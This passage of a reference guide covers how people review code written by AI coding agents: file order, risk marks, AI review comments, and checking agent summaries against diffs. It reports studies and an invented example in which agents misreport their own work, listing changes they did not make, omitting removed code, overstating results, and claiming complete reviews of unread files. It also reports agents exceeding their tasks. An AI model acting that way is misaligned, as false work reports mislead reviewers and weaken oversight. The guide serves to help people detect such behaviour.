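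The true effect of AI authorship is probably smaller than these figures, because the questions about AI always came second and, unlike the questions about human authors, asked about further explanation from a human. The survey also did not measure how often agents' refactorings break something. The caution is still reasonable, because passing tests are weak evidence that behavior is unchanged if they don't cover the affected code, and an agent can describe a change as a pure refactoring without having checked.

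Further explanation from the agent would not settle the matter, but a reviewer can check much of the claim directly:

1. **Ask for a list of the refactorings.** It should give the old and new name or location of each one. Anything in the diff that the list doesn't account for needs its own explanation.
2. **Look for edits inside moved code.** A refactoring-aware diff is best for this. Where none is available, Git's colors for moved lines can help.
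3. **Repeat simple renames.** Many editors can rename something throughout a project. If the reviewer does this on the old version and compares the result with the agent's commit, any remaining difference is something the agent added.
4. **Check what the code depends on in its new place.** This includes settings, constants with the same name, saved data and any code that looks things up by name.
5. **Run the old tests on the new code.** If the agent changed the tests in the same commit, the reviewer should first make sure that it only updated names and locations. Where tests are missing, it is best to write them before the refactoring, as OpenStack reviewers suggested, so that they record how the original code behaved.

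## Directing attention to the right files and lines

A clear diff helps only with the lines a reviewer looks at. Few people read every line of a large change with equal care, and which parts they read most carefully depends partly on things that have little to do with risk, such as the first letter of a file's name.

### Where reviewers look

Eye trackers record where on the screen a person is looking. Researchers divide the recording into fixations, when the eye rests on one spot for more than about 200 milliseconds, and saccades, the quick jumps between them. Total fixation time on a block of code shows how long someone spent on it. Saccade length is a rough measure of thoroughness, since short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long jumps suggest skimming. Neither measure shows whether the reader understood the code.

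In a small experiment from 2006, Uwano and colleagues found that reviewers tended to scan a whole program quickly before concentrating on particular lines. Those who cut this first scan short took longer to find the defect. The programs were very short, so the result may not carry over to a change with 40 files.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested whether people look differently at code labeled as AI-written. They asked 32 practitioners from 20 organizations to review four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but the researchers labeled some blocks as the output of a fictional AI tool. They rotated the labels so that each block was labeled for only some participants. The label added about 15 seconds of fixation time (60 percent) on a complex 25-line block and about 5 seconds (33 percent) on a six-line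 block with nested conditions. It made almost no difference on simple code.

Saccade length did not change, so participants seem to have scanned the labeled code no more thoroughly, although many said they had. The extra time may still have been useful. Khojah and colleagues cite a study by Chandrika and colleagues in which people who looked longer at faulty code also found more bugs. But Khojah and colleagues did not measure how many of their planted faults the participants found, so we can't tell whether the label improved the reviews. We also can't isolate the effect of AI authorship, because the label came with highlighting and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants said they had used the prompt in their review, and some kept looking back and forth to check that the code matched it.

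Khojah and colleagues summarize an earlier experiment by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a machine had produced the patch. This is a sensible way to check code whose author can't explain it, provided the tests are good.

Disclosing AI authorship also improved results in the laboratory study mentioned earlier. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave participants, mostly students, Java programs with 12 bugs that Copilot had produced, and told half the participants where the code came from. Those who were told fixed 57.7 percent of the bugs, compared with 44.6 percent for the others, and reported putting in more effort. Of the 14 people who were not told, 11 did not realize that AI had written the code. However, the difference in bugs fixed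 was barely statistically significant, and the participants could run and edit the programs, which is a different task from reading a diff.

Labels can also affect how people read a patch without affecting whether they accept it. In *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), 37 students reviewed patches with randomly varied labels for priority and for the author's seniority. They spent more time on patches marked as high priority and rated them as better, but were no more or less likely to accept them.

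### Why the last file is at a disadvantage

GitHub and most other review tools list the changed files alphabetically. *First Come First Served* tested whether a file's place in the list affects what reviewers find. Participants reviewed a change to five files of similar length, with one defect in the first file and another in the last. About half of the participants saw these two files in swapped positions.

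One defect was in a discount rule. According to the documentation, customers at levels 2 to 4 get a discount, but the code checked for levels above 2, a mistake similar to confusing `>` and `>=` in the late-fee example. The other was a missing `break`, which made the program continue into the next case and raise the shipping cost twice.

| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
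|---|---|---|
| Wrong boundary in the discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

In the original wording, developers had "64% lower odds" of finding the boundary defect when its file came last. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't:

odds = p / (1 − p)

A 50 percent chance means odds of 1. Lowering these by 64 percent leaves odds of 0.36, or a chance of about 26 percent (0.36/1.36). In the experiment, reviewers' chance of finding the defect fell from 61 to 36 percent when it was in the last file, a relative drop of about 41 percent.

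Later papers sometimes misquote this result. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) write in *Does Order Matter?* that reviewers were 64 percent more likely to detect bugs in the first file. The counts give 69 percent (61/36), so the mistake makes little difference here, but it would matter for an easier defect. If 90 percent of reviewers found a defect in the first file, the same 64 percent drop in odds would leave 76 percent finding it in the last, so they would be only 18 percent more likely to find it in the first file.

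File position had no statistically significant effect on whether reviewers found the missing `break`. The researchers suggest that reviewers can recognize this defect as a familiar pattern, while the discount rule requires them to compare the code with its documentation. This is plausible, but the experiment was too small to establish it. Fewer reviewers also found the missing `break` when it was in the last file, and a rough calculation from the counts shows that the difference between position's effects on the two defects could easily be due to chance.

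Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1 minutes, but about three quarters denied that a file's position had affected whether they found the defects. Teams therefore can't find out whether file order matters just by asking reviewers.

### What repository records add

*First Come First Served* also examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files later in the list received fewer comments, with a modest correlation of −0.20. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues, 2023) found a weaker correlation, −0.12, in reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, a large program for writing code. However, comments are an incomplete record of what reviewers read, because a reviewer can read a file without commenting on it.

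Rahman, Codabux and Roy also studied bugs fixed later, using 330,343 merged pull requests from 182 projects. For each file, they checked the next pull request that changed it. If that pull request contained a bug fix to the file, identified by words such as "fix" or "error" in the commit messages, they counted the earlier review as having missed a bug. By this measure, the share of files with a missed bug rose from 56.7 percent in first position to 61.5 percent in thirtieth.

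The association between position and missed bugs is very weak, with a correlation of 0.02, and it does not show that position causes reviewers to miss bugs. Only changes with at least 30 files have a thirtieth file, so the comparison mixes the effect of position with other differences between large and small changes. Alphabetical order also tends to put the same kinds of file in the same places, for example `tests` after `src`. A bug fix in the next change does not prove that the earlier change introduced the bug or that its reviewer could have seen it. More than half of all files counted as having a missed bug, which suggests that the measure is too broad.

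The rate also varied with the number of files changed. It was around 60 percent for changes to two or three files and to more than 20, but 35.1 percent for changes to ten. The researchers suggest that very small changes leave out context that reviewers need. They warn against treating ten files as a target.

The number of files was more clearly related to comments. Each additional file in a pull request was associated with 8.7 percent lower odds that any given file would receive a comment. These reductions multiply, so with ten more files the odds are about 40 percent of what they were (0.913¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). If each file in a five-file change had a 30 percent chance of a comment, each file in a 15-file change would have about a 15 percent chance. The average number of files with comments would rise from 1.5 to 2.2, but the average number without any would rise from 3.5 to 12.8. Some of those files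 may need no comment, since large changes often include many small, routine edits.

Files that later needed a bug fix had 17 percent higher odds of receiving a comment. Reviewers may therefore have some sense of which files are difficult, even when they don't find the bug.

### Comparing file orders

Many reviewers already depart from the alphabetical list. Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues (2025), in *Not One to Rule Them All*, reconstructed the order in which reviewers commented on files in 23,241 pull requests. In 44.6 percent of the pull requests, the reviewer went back at least once to a file higher up the list. These reviewers commented on a slightly larger share of the files than those who kept to the order (42.1 percent compared with 39.0 percent) and approved fewer changes at the first attempt. This doesn't show that departing from the order makes reviewers more thorough, because commenting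 on more files also gives them more chances to depart from it. Reviewers tended to stay closer to the list in larger reviews.

**Largest edits first.** About 21 percent of the reviews that departed from alphabetical order went strictly from the largest edit to the smallest. Bagirov and colleagues used 9,475 reviews to test how early this order would have placed a file that reviewers commented on. An order scored 1 if its first file had a comment, 1/2 if the first file with a comment was second, and so on. Largest-first averaged 0.560 and alphabetical order 0.538. The true advantage may be greater, because the reviewers had seen the files alphabetically and probably commented more on the early ones. But large edits also attract comments because they contain more to comment on. An agent's largest edit may be moved or generated code that needs little reading.

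A review tool can use a language model to compare the edits in each file with the pull request's title and description, then list the most similar files first. About 18 percent of the reviews that departed from alphabetical order followed this one, though some reviews will match any order by coincidence. This order helps readers find the main part of a change. Its serious weakness for agent changes is that an edit nobody requested will probably have little in common with the description and so appear near the bottom.

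A more promising method orders files by their predicted need for comments or revisions. In a test by Olewicki and colleagues, described by Bouraffa and colleagues, 29 experienced reviewers left 23 percent more comments with this order than with alphabetical order. They were also somewhat better at identifying the files that needed attention.

Dependency order puts a function next to the code that calls it. This should help with delocalized defects, since the places to compare are close together. In an earlier survey of 1,355 developers by Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 66 percent asked for dependency-based grouping and the freedom to change the order, and only 10 percent thought alphabetical order was best. Baum and colleagues' principles for ordering files also recommend keeping related ones together. The principles draw on records of 292 review sessions, interviews and a survey, so they reflect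 what reviewers do and want more than how many defects reviewers find.

Bouraffa and colleagues also summarize an experiment by Spadini and colleagues with 93 developers. Those who read the tests first found more of the defects in the tests than the others did, and the same share of defects in the main code. Reading the tests first is therefore a good choice when an agent has changed both the tests and the code.

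None of these orders is best for every change. Dependency order is a sensible default because it helps reviewers compare related code, but it doesn't determine which group of files to read first. That choice should depend on how much damage a mistake in each group would do.

### Marking risky files and lines

Risk marks can direct attention to particular lines within a file, which file order can't do. A tool scores the risk of each file or line and highlights those with the highest scores. Meta's ARCTIC system, for instance, ranks regions of a diff. Scores can be based on the size of the edit, how much other code depends on it, the file's history or an AI reviewer's findings.

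Tools differ in how they use a file's history to judge risk. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) presents a design by researchers at JetBrains and Lund University that rates an edit as riskier if the file or line has rarely changed before. The paper also mentions a commercial tool, CodeAnt, that treats frequent change as a warning sign. Both ideas make sense, because a tax rule that nobody has touched in five years may be something the whole program depends on, while a file that needs fixing every week is probably hard to get right. A team can check which signal suits its own code by listing past bugs and counting how many were in lines that each signal would have flagged.

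The design has three levels, which came out of workshops with developers. Seventeen took part in the first workshop, and seven of them returned to sketch solutions:

1. **Overview.** The reviewer sees diagrams of the affected parts of the program and an AI-written tour of the change. Another view shows how many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) the agent spent on each part, which may reveal parts that it neglected or made too complicated.
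2. **File analysis.** Each file has a risk score, as do individual lines. An AI "judge" looks for bugs and security problems and rates its findings with red, yellow and green lights. This level also shows the limits on what the agent may do on the user's computer.
3. **Code snippets.** The tool divides the change into the smallest sets of edits that can go in without breaking the program or its tests, and links each set to the part of the prompt it came from.

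The researchers then surveyed practitioners and kept 43 responses after discarding 54 that appeared to be AI-generated. On a scale from 1 to 5, the overview scored 3.50, file analysis 3.69 and code snippets 3.91. Sixty-three percent of respondents expected to need less effort than with their current tools. But the respondents had only watched an animated demonstration with AI judgments prepared in advance, and about a third had taken part in the workshops or their trial runs. The survey shows that developers like the idea, but it didn't test whether the marks are accurate or whether reviewers would find more defects with them.

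Even accurate marks can do harm if people stop reading everything else. Let m be the share of defects that are in marked code:

overall detection rate = m × detection rate in marked code + (1 − m) × detection rate in unmarked code

Suppose reviewers find 50 percent of defects without marks, but with marks they find 70 percent of the defects in marked code and only 20 percent of those elsewhere. The overall rate then rises to 60 percent if the marks cover 80 percent of the defects, stays at 50 percent if they cover 60 percent, and falls to 40 percent if they cover 40 percent.

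### How AI comments steer human reviewers

Comments from an AI reviewer act as risk marks too, because they draw attention to particular lines. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers, nearly all of them professionals. The developers reviewed small programs in which the researchers had planted bugs and other problems, such as duplicated code. They did some reviews without help, some starting from a review by GPT-4, and some starting from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written this last review but presented it as automated.

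| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of problems reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Typical share of planted problems found | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on by all reviewers together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

People who started from GPT-4's review reported more problems than people working alone, but the additional ones were mostly minor. They found no more of the planted problems and saved no time. They also concentrated their comments on the lines GPT-4 had pointed out, while people working alone spread theirs more widely.

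A rough calculation suggests that participants found only about one in seven of the problems GPT-4 had missed. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42 percent of the planted problems on average, and participants ended up with 50 percent. If they had searched for the rest as successfully as people working alone, they would have reached about 71 percent (0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5). The true share may be higher or lower than one in seven, because the calculation mixes an average with a median. The problems GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people to find.

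Current AI reviewers are much better than GPT-4, so following their comments will lead people to more of the defects. But if the AI catches most of the defects, human reviewers add value mainly by finding the rest, which are in places the AI's comments don't point to.

An existing comment doesn't always narrow people's attention. *First Come First Served* describes another experiment by Spadini and colleagues, in which participants saw a comment that pointed out one bug. The comment did not make them overlook other types of bug, and it seemed to remind them of a kind they would not normally check for. One explanation is that readers can see that a single comment leaves the rest of the work to them, while a long AI review looks finished.

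Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the reviewer has submitted their own comments, but reviewers may then spend time describing problems the AI has already found. When an agent made the changes, the person who set the task can prevent much of this duplicated work by dealing with the AI's comments before asking anyone else to review. The reviewer then starts with a corrected diff and doesn't open the resolved comments until the end.

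### A recommended reading order

No experiment has tested the following order as a whole, but each step has some support from the evidence above:

1. **Scan the whole change once.** Look at the request, the list of files and roughly what happened in each one, without judging any of it yet.
2. **Choose the code where a mistake would do the most damage.** Read its tests first, then the code itself, while still fresh.
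3. **Follow the connections.** Read the settings and functions that this code uses, then the places that call it.
4. **Read the remaining files from the bottom of the list up.** The files at the bottom are the ones that the usual order neglects.
5. **Open the risk marks and AI comments.** Check each one against the code.
6. **Return to the unmarked code.** Look again at any new logic that has neither a mark nor a comment.

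Suppose an agent changes the grace period for late fees in six (invented) files:

| File | Place in alphabetical list | Suggested place | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tests/test_fees.py` | 5 | 1 | Shows the expected behavior and any weakened test |
| `fees.py` | 4 | 2 | Decides who pays |
| `config.py` | 2 | 3 | Sets the number of days that `fees.py` uses |
| `api.py` | 1 | 4 | Calls the fee rule |
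| `web/invoice.py` | 6 | 5 | Displays the result |
| `docs/fees.md` | 3 | 6 | A mistake here costs the least |

On GitHub, the reviewer can simply pick the files from the list in this order. Git can also display a diff in any order. The reviewer saves the file names in a text file, here called `review-order.txt`, with one name or pattern per line:

```
tests/test_fees.py
fees.py
config.py
api.py
web/*
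docs/*
```

The command `git diff -Oreview-order.txt main...agent-branch` shows the files in the order listed in `review-order.txt`, followed by any that are not on the list. An agent can draft the list, but the reviewer should check it, because an agent that didn't recognize a risk when it wrote the code may also place that code too low on the list.

If two people review the same change, they should start at opposite ends. *First Come First Served* reports that 61 percent of reviewers found the boundary defect when its file came first, and 36 percent when it came last. If two reviewers both reach that file last, the chance that at least one finds the defect is about 59 percent (1 − 0.64²). If one reads the file first and the other reads it last, the chance is about 75 percent (1 − 0.39 × 0.64). It would be 85 percent if both read the file first, but only for defects in that file. These figures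 assume that the reviewers work independently, so neither should see the other's comments before finishing.

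## Checking the agent's summary against its changes

A reviewer usually first learns about a change from its summary, which pull requests show above the diff. A good summary explains why someone wanted the change, what it should and shouldn't affect, and how the author tested it, which the code can't show by itself. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (2026), which analyzed 80,000 pull requests, found that developers value statements of purpose and explanations of the code because these preserve the reasons for a change.

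When an agent writes both the code and the summary, the reviewer has to check one against the other. Suppose a shop's checkout page sometimes freezes. A developer asks an agent to add a five-second timeout to the exchange-rate request, so that checkout doesn't hang when the rate service is down, and to log each timeout. The agent returns this (invented) patch:

```diff
 def fetch_rates(url):
-    for attempt in range(3):
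-        try:
-            return requests.get(url).json()
-        except requests.ConnectionError:
-            if attempt == 2:
-                raise
+    response = requests.get(url, timeout=5)
+    return response.json()
```

Its summary reads: "Adds a five-second timeout to the exchange-rate request and logs each timeout, so checkout no longer hangs. All tests pass."

The summary leaves out the removal of the retry. The old code tried up to three times when a connection failed, and the new code tries once. The summary also lists logging that isn't in the patch. "No longer hangs" is too strong, because this Python library applies the timeout to the wait for a connection and for each new piece of data, not to the whole download. A service that sends a few bytes every few seconds could still freeze the page. A reviewer who has read the summary may still look for the timeout, find it and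 approve the patch.

### How often summaries and changes disagree

Estimates range from under 2 percent to over a third, largely because researchers count different things. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 agent pull requests with a simple formula:

score = 0.3 × length match + 0.4 × file-type match + 0.3 × task match

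The three parts measure whether the description is long enough for the size of the change, whether the agent changed the kinds of file the description mentions, and whether the wording suits the type of task. A score below 0.61 counts as a serious mismatch, and 406 pull requests (1.7 percent) scored that low. A description that gets zero for file types and full marks for the other two parts scores 0.6 and is flagged. If the zero is for length instead, it scores 0.7 and passes. The formula could therefore easily miss a removed retry. On 600 pull requests that people had labeled, the formula found only 55 percent of the clear mismatches, and 74 percent of its flags were correct.

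Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 partial or clear mismatches by hand. In 45 percent, the description listed changes that the agent had not made. In another 22 percent, it left out significant changes, and in 19 percent it contained placeholder text.

Projects accepted 28 percent of the pull requests whose descriptions seriously mismatched their changes and 80 percent of the others. Much of this gap comes from GitHub's Copilot, so it may not mean that reviewers notice false descriptions. Copilot produced 234 of the 406 mismatches, and projects accepted only eight of those. Some were probably unfinished work, since the researchers advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress). Without Copilot, the acceptance rates calculated from the published figures are 62 percent for mismatched descriptions and 82 percent for the rest.

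Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, reached a more favorable conclusion from 24,014 merged agent pull requests and 5,081 merged human ones. They measured how similar each description was to its diff, both in shared words and in meaning as represented by two language models:

| Mean similarity | Agent | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words, with rare words counting more | 0.12 | 0.10 |
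| Meaning, according to CodeBERT | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Meaning, according to GraphCodeBERT | 0.83 | 0.78 |

These scores suggest that agents' descriptions match the topics of their code at least as well as people's do, but they don't measure whether the descriptions are true. The researchers removed the plus and minus signs from the diffs before comparing the texts, so adding a retry and removing the same retry would look identical. A score of 0.94 also doesn't mean that 94 percent of a description is accurate, since nearly all descriptions scored high. When Gong and colleagues tried a similar method with another model, it flagged 60 percent of all pull requests, and only 8 percent of its flags in the labeled sample were correct.

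Checking individual claims gives a much higher error rate. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports that agents gave their users against the session records, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of them. These were reports in a conversation rather than pull request descriptions.

In a separate set of 339 such claims, which agents had admitted or corrected after a user objected, 69 percent overstated what the work had achieved. One agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the results, but the search page still requested 100 at a time. The diff would have shown the new limit but not that it had no effect.

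Reviewers can't check some claims against a diff, such as a statement that the agent checked every call to a function. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had twelve models review sets of files. The agents left at least one file unread in 68 percent of runs. In 80 percent of those runs, they either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files. The tasks did not involve changing code, but the result is a good reason to check such claims against the session record.

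An AI checker can help if it has that record and specific instructions. Yang and colleagues built one that looks for the kinds of false claim they had identified. It caught 87 percent of the false claims in the sampled reports, and 91 percent of its objections were correct. The same model caught 60 percent when asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

### Description style and reviewers' responses

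A clear layout is no guarantee of accuracy, though it may affect how people respond. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, compared 33,596 pull requests by five agents:

| Agent | Notable features of descriptions | Merged | Median time until merged or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Headings and lists | 83% | About 1 minute |
| Cursor | Plain, polite text | 65% | 54 minutes |
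| Claude Code | Long text, emojis | 59% | 2 hours |
| Devin | Standard title format | 54% | 9 hours |
| Copilot | Long text, code blocks | 43% | 13 hours |

Watanabe and colleagues suggest that structured descriptions may help reviewers understand a change faster, but warn that simpler changes or better code could also explain the pattern. Codex made smaller changes, and a median of about one minute leaves little time to read both a description and a diff. Cursor received the largest share of negative comments but had the second-highest merge rate, so the tone of comments is a poor guide to whether a change will be merged.

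*Generative AI for Pull Request Descriptions* (2024) found that pull requests with descriptions written by Copilot spent 19.3 fewer hours in review on average and were more likely to be merged. Neither result shows that reviewers found more defects, and a persuasive but wrong description could also speed up approval.

### How ARCTIC compares intent with code

Meta built ARCTIC to measure what it calls drift, the gap between what a developer wanted and what an agent did. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, describe a process with four steps:

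1. A model infers the developer's goals from the conversation with the agent, the change's title, summary and test plan, any plan the agent wrote, and linked tasks or documents. It does not see the code.
2. An agent translates the diff back into a numbered list of changes. It sees the code but not the summary, the test plan or the conversation.
3. A model compares the goals with the list and gives a drift score from 0 to 100. It considers whether the change meets each goal fully, partly or not at all, and whether the agent made harmful changes that nobody requested. Useful additions, such as a missing safety check, don't raise the score.
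4. A tool called Spotlight proposes regions of the diff that need scrutiny. A second pass discards weak proposals, and the reviewer sees the few most serious ones with reasons.

The scores fall into five bands. A score up to 10 means the change meets every goal and contains nothing harmful, and a score up to 25 allows trivial deviations. The next two bands, up to 50 and up to 75, cover increasingly incomplete or risky changes. Scores above 75 are for changes that meet none of the goals or do serious damage, such as deleting functionality. The timeout patch is hard to place because it meets the main goal but also deletes a retry.

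The second step is valuable because a misleading summary can't influence the list of changes, but the summary can still influence the first step. If the agent had written that it removed the retry "to simplify error handling", ARCTIC might treat this as one of the developer's goals, and the removal would no longer look like drift.

### ARCTIC's results

Maddila and colleagues tested each part on a separate benchmark of changes from inside Meta:

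| Part | Changes tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | 121 | 88% of inferred goals were correct, and the system found 88% of the real ones |
| Drift | 118 | The score was in the right band 64% of the time and off by 10 points on average |
| Spotlight | 298, of which 208 had a known problem | One of the top five findings was in the right place for 10% of the changes with problems, compared with 3% for Meta's existing AI reviewer |

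ARCTIC's drift ratings agreed with human ratings with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.907, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This measure weights each error by the square of its distance, so a miss by four bands counts 16 times as much as a miss by one, and the high score means that large errors were rare. Of the 21 changes that ARCTIC placed in the best band, 20 belonged there. But it correctly placed only 7 of 20 changes with moderate drift and 9 of 25 with significant drift. Changes that do most of what was asked plus something risky are likely to fall in these two bands.

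Spotlight was also about six times faster than the existing AI reviewer. But someone who read only its top five regions would miss most known problems. As in other benchmarks of AI reviewers, some findings that didn't match a known problem may still have been real problems.

Meta then introduced ARCTIC in stages in spring 2026. Engineers approved 101 of the 112 inferred intents they rated. To measure the effect on drift, the researchers compared 193 pairs of consecutive versions of the same change in which the earlier version scored above 25. Drift fell by 11.8 points on average. Part of that fall may be an artifact of selecting high-scoring versions, because some will have scored high by chance and would tend to score lower the next time.

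Authors who saw the score reduced drift by 5.8 points more than those who didn't. The reported p-value of 0.026 is from a one-sided test, which checks only whether showing the score helps. A two-sided test would give about 0.05. The authors who saw the score had also chosen to use the new interface, so they may have been more careful to begin with. ARCTIC itself measured the outcome, so the study can't show whether the code contained fewer defects.

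Meta also lets authors approve some of their own changes without waiting for a colleague when ARCTIC finds little drift and Spotlight finds nothing. Maddila and colleagues report that nobody has attributed a defect to these changes since launch. This is weak evidence that the changes are safe, because someone has to notice a defect and trace it to its source, which can take months. Like Meta's RADAR system, ARCTIC selects changes that look safe. Even if authors had approved 300 such changes with no defects, the true defect rate could plausibly be as high as 1 percent (3/300, a standard approximation of the 95 percent limit).

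Developers reverted 0.33 percent of the self-reviewed changes, compared with 0.17 percent of ordinary ones. Reverts have many causes, but the difference gives no reason to think self-review is safer. Meta evaluated its own tool on data it can't release, so outsiders can't check the results.

### Matching the two lists by hand

A reviewer can make the same comparison without ARCTIC:

1. List what the person asked for, using the original request and any later instructions. Include the purpose and any limits, such as "don't change the database".
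2. List what changed, using only the diff. Describe each change by its effect, and read removed lines as carefully as added ones.
3. Match the items on the two lists.
4. Investigate whatever is left over on either list.
5. Compare the summary with both lists and correct it before merging, because later readers will rely on it.

For the timeout patch, the result looks like this:

| Asked for | Changed | Finding |
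|---|---|---|
| Five-second timeout | The request now has one | Match |
| Log of each timeout | Nothing | Missing, although the summary lists it |
| Checkout doesn't hang | The program limits each wait but not the total | Partly met |
| Nothing | The program no longer retries failed connections | Unrequested, and missing from the summary |

The agent has to add the missing log, but the removed retry needs more thought. Customers may now see an error after a brief network fault that the old code would have handled. But the agent may have removed the retry because three attempts of five seconds each could keep a customer waiting for 15 seconds. The developer might restore the retry with a shorter timeout, or decide that a quick error is better.

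Developers often complain about leftovers on both lists. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to something an agent had done. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38 percent of them and gone beyond the task in 10 percent. These are shares of the problems that developers noticed and raised, so they don't show how often agents make either mistake.

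The method works only if the list of changes is specific. For the late-fee patch at the start of this reference, the entry "gives the grace period a name" would match the request but omit the change from `>` to `>=`. For a long diff, a separate AI session can draft the list, as long as it isn't given the summary or the original conversation. The reviewer should then check the draft against the diff, especially where the patch deletes code or changes a condition.

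### When to read the summary

Experienced reviewers usually start with the summary. In *Code Review Comprehension*, Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) watched ten of them carry out 25 reviews. In 23 of those reviews, the reviewers began by gathering context, typically from the title and description. They formed an expectation of the change and then compared the code with it. One reviewer said, "This is pretty much what I expected to see. So I'll just approve it."

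This approach saves time and is reasonable when the expectation comes from a plan the reviewer and author agreed on. If it comes from an agent's summary, the reviewer may end up checking the code against that summary instead of the original request. The study did not measure how many defects the reviewers missed.

Other evidence suggests that explanations can both help and bias reviewers. *Towards debiasing code review support* (Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues, 2024) tested a guided tour of the author's comments that reviewers had to finish before starting their review. None of the three participants in the first test skipped a change, but the researchers noted that the tour could bias reviewers' comments. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), fuller explanations increased trust in an AI review tool among the 34 participants, but the experiment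 did not test whether the explanations helped people detect wrong advice. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's comments drew reviewers to particular lines, and reviewers kept 89 percent of the issues it had raised.

None of these studies compared reading a summary before the diff with reading it afterwards. Until someone does, a sensible compromise is to read the original request first, then the diff, then the agent's summary. The request gives reviewers the purpose they need without the agent's claims about what it achieved. Teams can make this easier by putting the request, word for word, at the top of the pull request and collapsing the agent's summary below it. If the task developed over a long conversation, the person who set it should write a short list of what they finally asked for.

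## Accepting or rejecting edits one by one in an editor

People who run an agent in an editor or a terminal can judge its edits before a pull request exists. They still remember what they asked for, and undoing an edit takes one click. But keeping some edits and undoing others can leave the program in a state that nobody has tested.

### What accepting an edit does

Some tools require approval before the agent writes to a file. In the Manual mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, the agent waits for approval before most edits and commands. In `acceptEdits` mode, meant for people who would rather read the diff afterwards, it edits project files without waiting for approval. In auto mode, now the usual starting mode for interactive sessions, a second model checks risky actions in the person's place.

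Other tools apply edits before the user reviews them. In Microsoft's editor VS Code, Copilot saves its edits to disk immediately and the editor marks them as pending, according to VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes*. The user can then keep or undo a single change, all changes in a file, or everything. Visual Studio, also from Microsoft, offers the same three options. OpenAI's Codex app uses Git instead. Users stage the hunks they want, which selects them for the next commit, and revert the ones they don't want, according to OpenAI's *Review*.

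Keeping an edit in VS Code only clears its pending mark. It doesn't commit anything, and any tests run before that point already used the edited files. This is easy to misunderstand. Another VS Code guide, *Reviewing and controlling agent changes*, wrongly says that edits are not saved until accepted. In *Purpose of accept/reject in editor view*, a post on the forum for Google's Antigravity editor, ivan_terrible asked how accepting an edit differed from ignoring it, since the code was already there.

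Some editors are moving away from having users accept or reject each edit. In the forum thread *Bring back per-change Apply + inline diff review*, a user of the AI editor Cursor complained of getting one button for a whole session that had added 1,181 lines and removed 413. Cursor's staff replied that the controls for single changes still existed, but that the default in the new agent window had shifted toward reviewing the whole session.

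### Choosing hunks for a commit

Programmers could select individual hunks long before AI editors existed. Darcs, a version control system from 2003, prompted users about each hunk when they recorded a change. Git's `git add -p` command similarly shows one hunk at a time and prompts the user to choose whether to stage it. The documentation for one recent review tool, *Diff Review*, compares its approve and reject keys to this command.

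Programmers mostly use `git add -p` on their own work, for example to leave out a line they added for debugging. They usually know which of their edits depend on one another, but someone choosing among an agent's edits has to work that out from the diff.

### Why keeping only the good edits can break the program

VS Code's guide gives the example of an agent that makes ten changes to a file, nine of them correct, and advises keeping the nine and undoing the other. This works only if none of the nine depends on the undone change. Accepting or rejecting ten changes individually allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and the agent has usually run only the one with all ten changes.

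Suppose an agent renames a function that two other files call (an invented example, without the hunk headers):

```diff
--- a/prices.py
+++ b/prices.py
-def price(item):
+def net_price(item):
     return item.cost - item.discount
--- a/cart.py
+++ b/cart.py
-    total = sum(prices.price(i) for i in items)
+    total = sum(prices.net_price(i) for i in items)
--- a/refunds.py
+++ b/refunds.py
-    amount = prices.price(item)
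+    amount = prices.net_price(item)
```

The reviewer didn't ask for any change to refunds, so they undo the edit to `refunds.py` and keep the others. The restored file calls `price`, which no longer exists. Python looks up the name only when it runs that line, so the shop works normally until a customer requests a refund. In many other languages, the compiler would report the error before the program ran.

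When three edits depend on one another, only two of the eight possible combinations work: accepting all three or rejecting all three. In a patch of ten edits that renames a function, updates its six callers and makes three unrelated changes, at most 16 (2 × 2³) of the 1,024 combinations can work. Grouping the rename and the caller updates into a single choice leaves the reviewer with four decisions instead of ten.

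A mismatch can also produce wrong results without an error. Suppose a function returns a 15 percent discount as 15. The agent changes it to return 0.15 and removes a division by 100 from the calling code. If the reviewer rejects only the second edit, customers get a 0.15 percent discount, and only a test that checks the amount will fail.

Some dependencies between edits run in only one direction. A reviewer can accept a new function and reject the call to it, which leaves the function unused, but the call won't work without the function.

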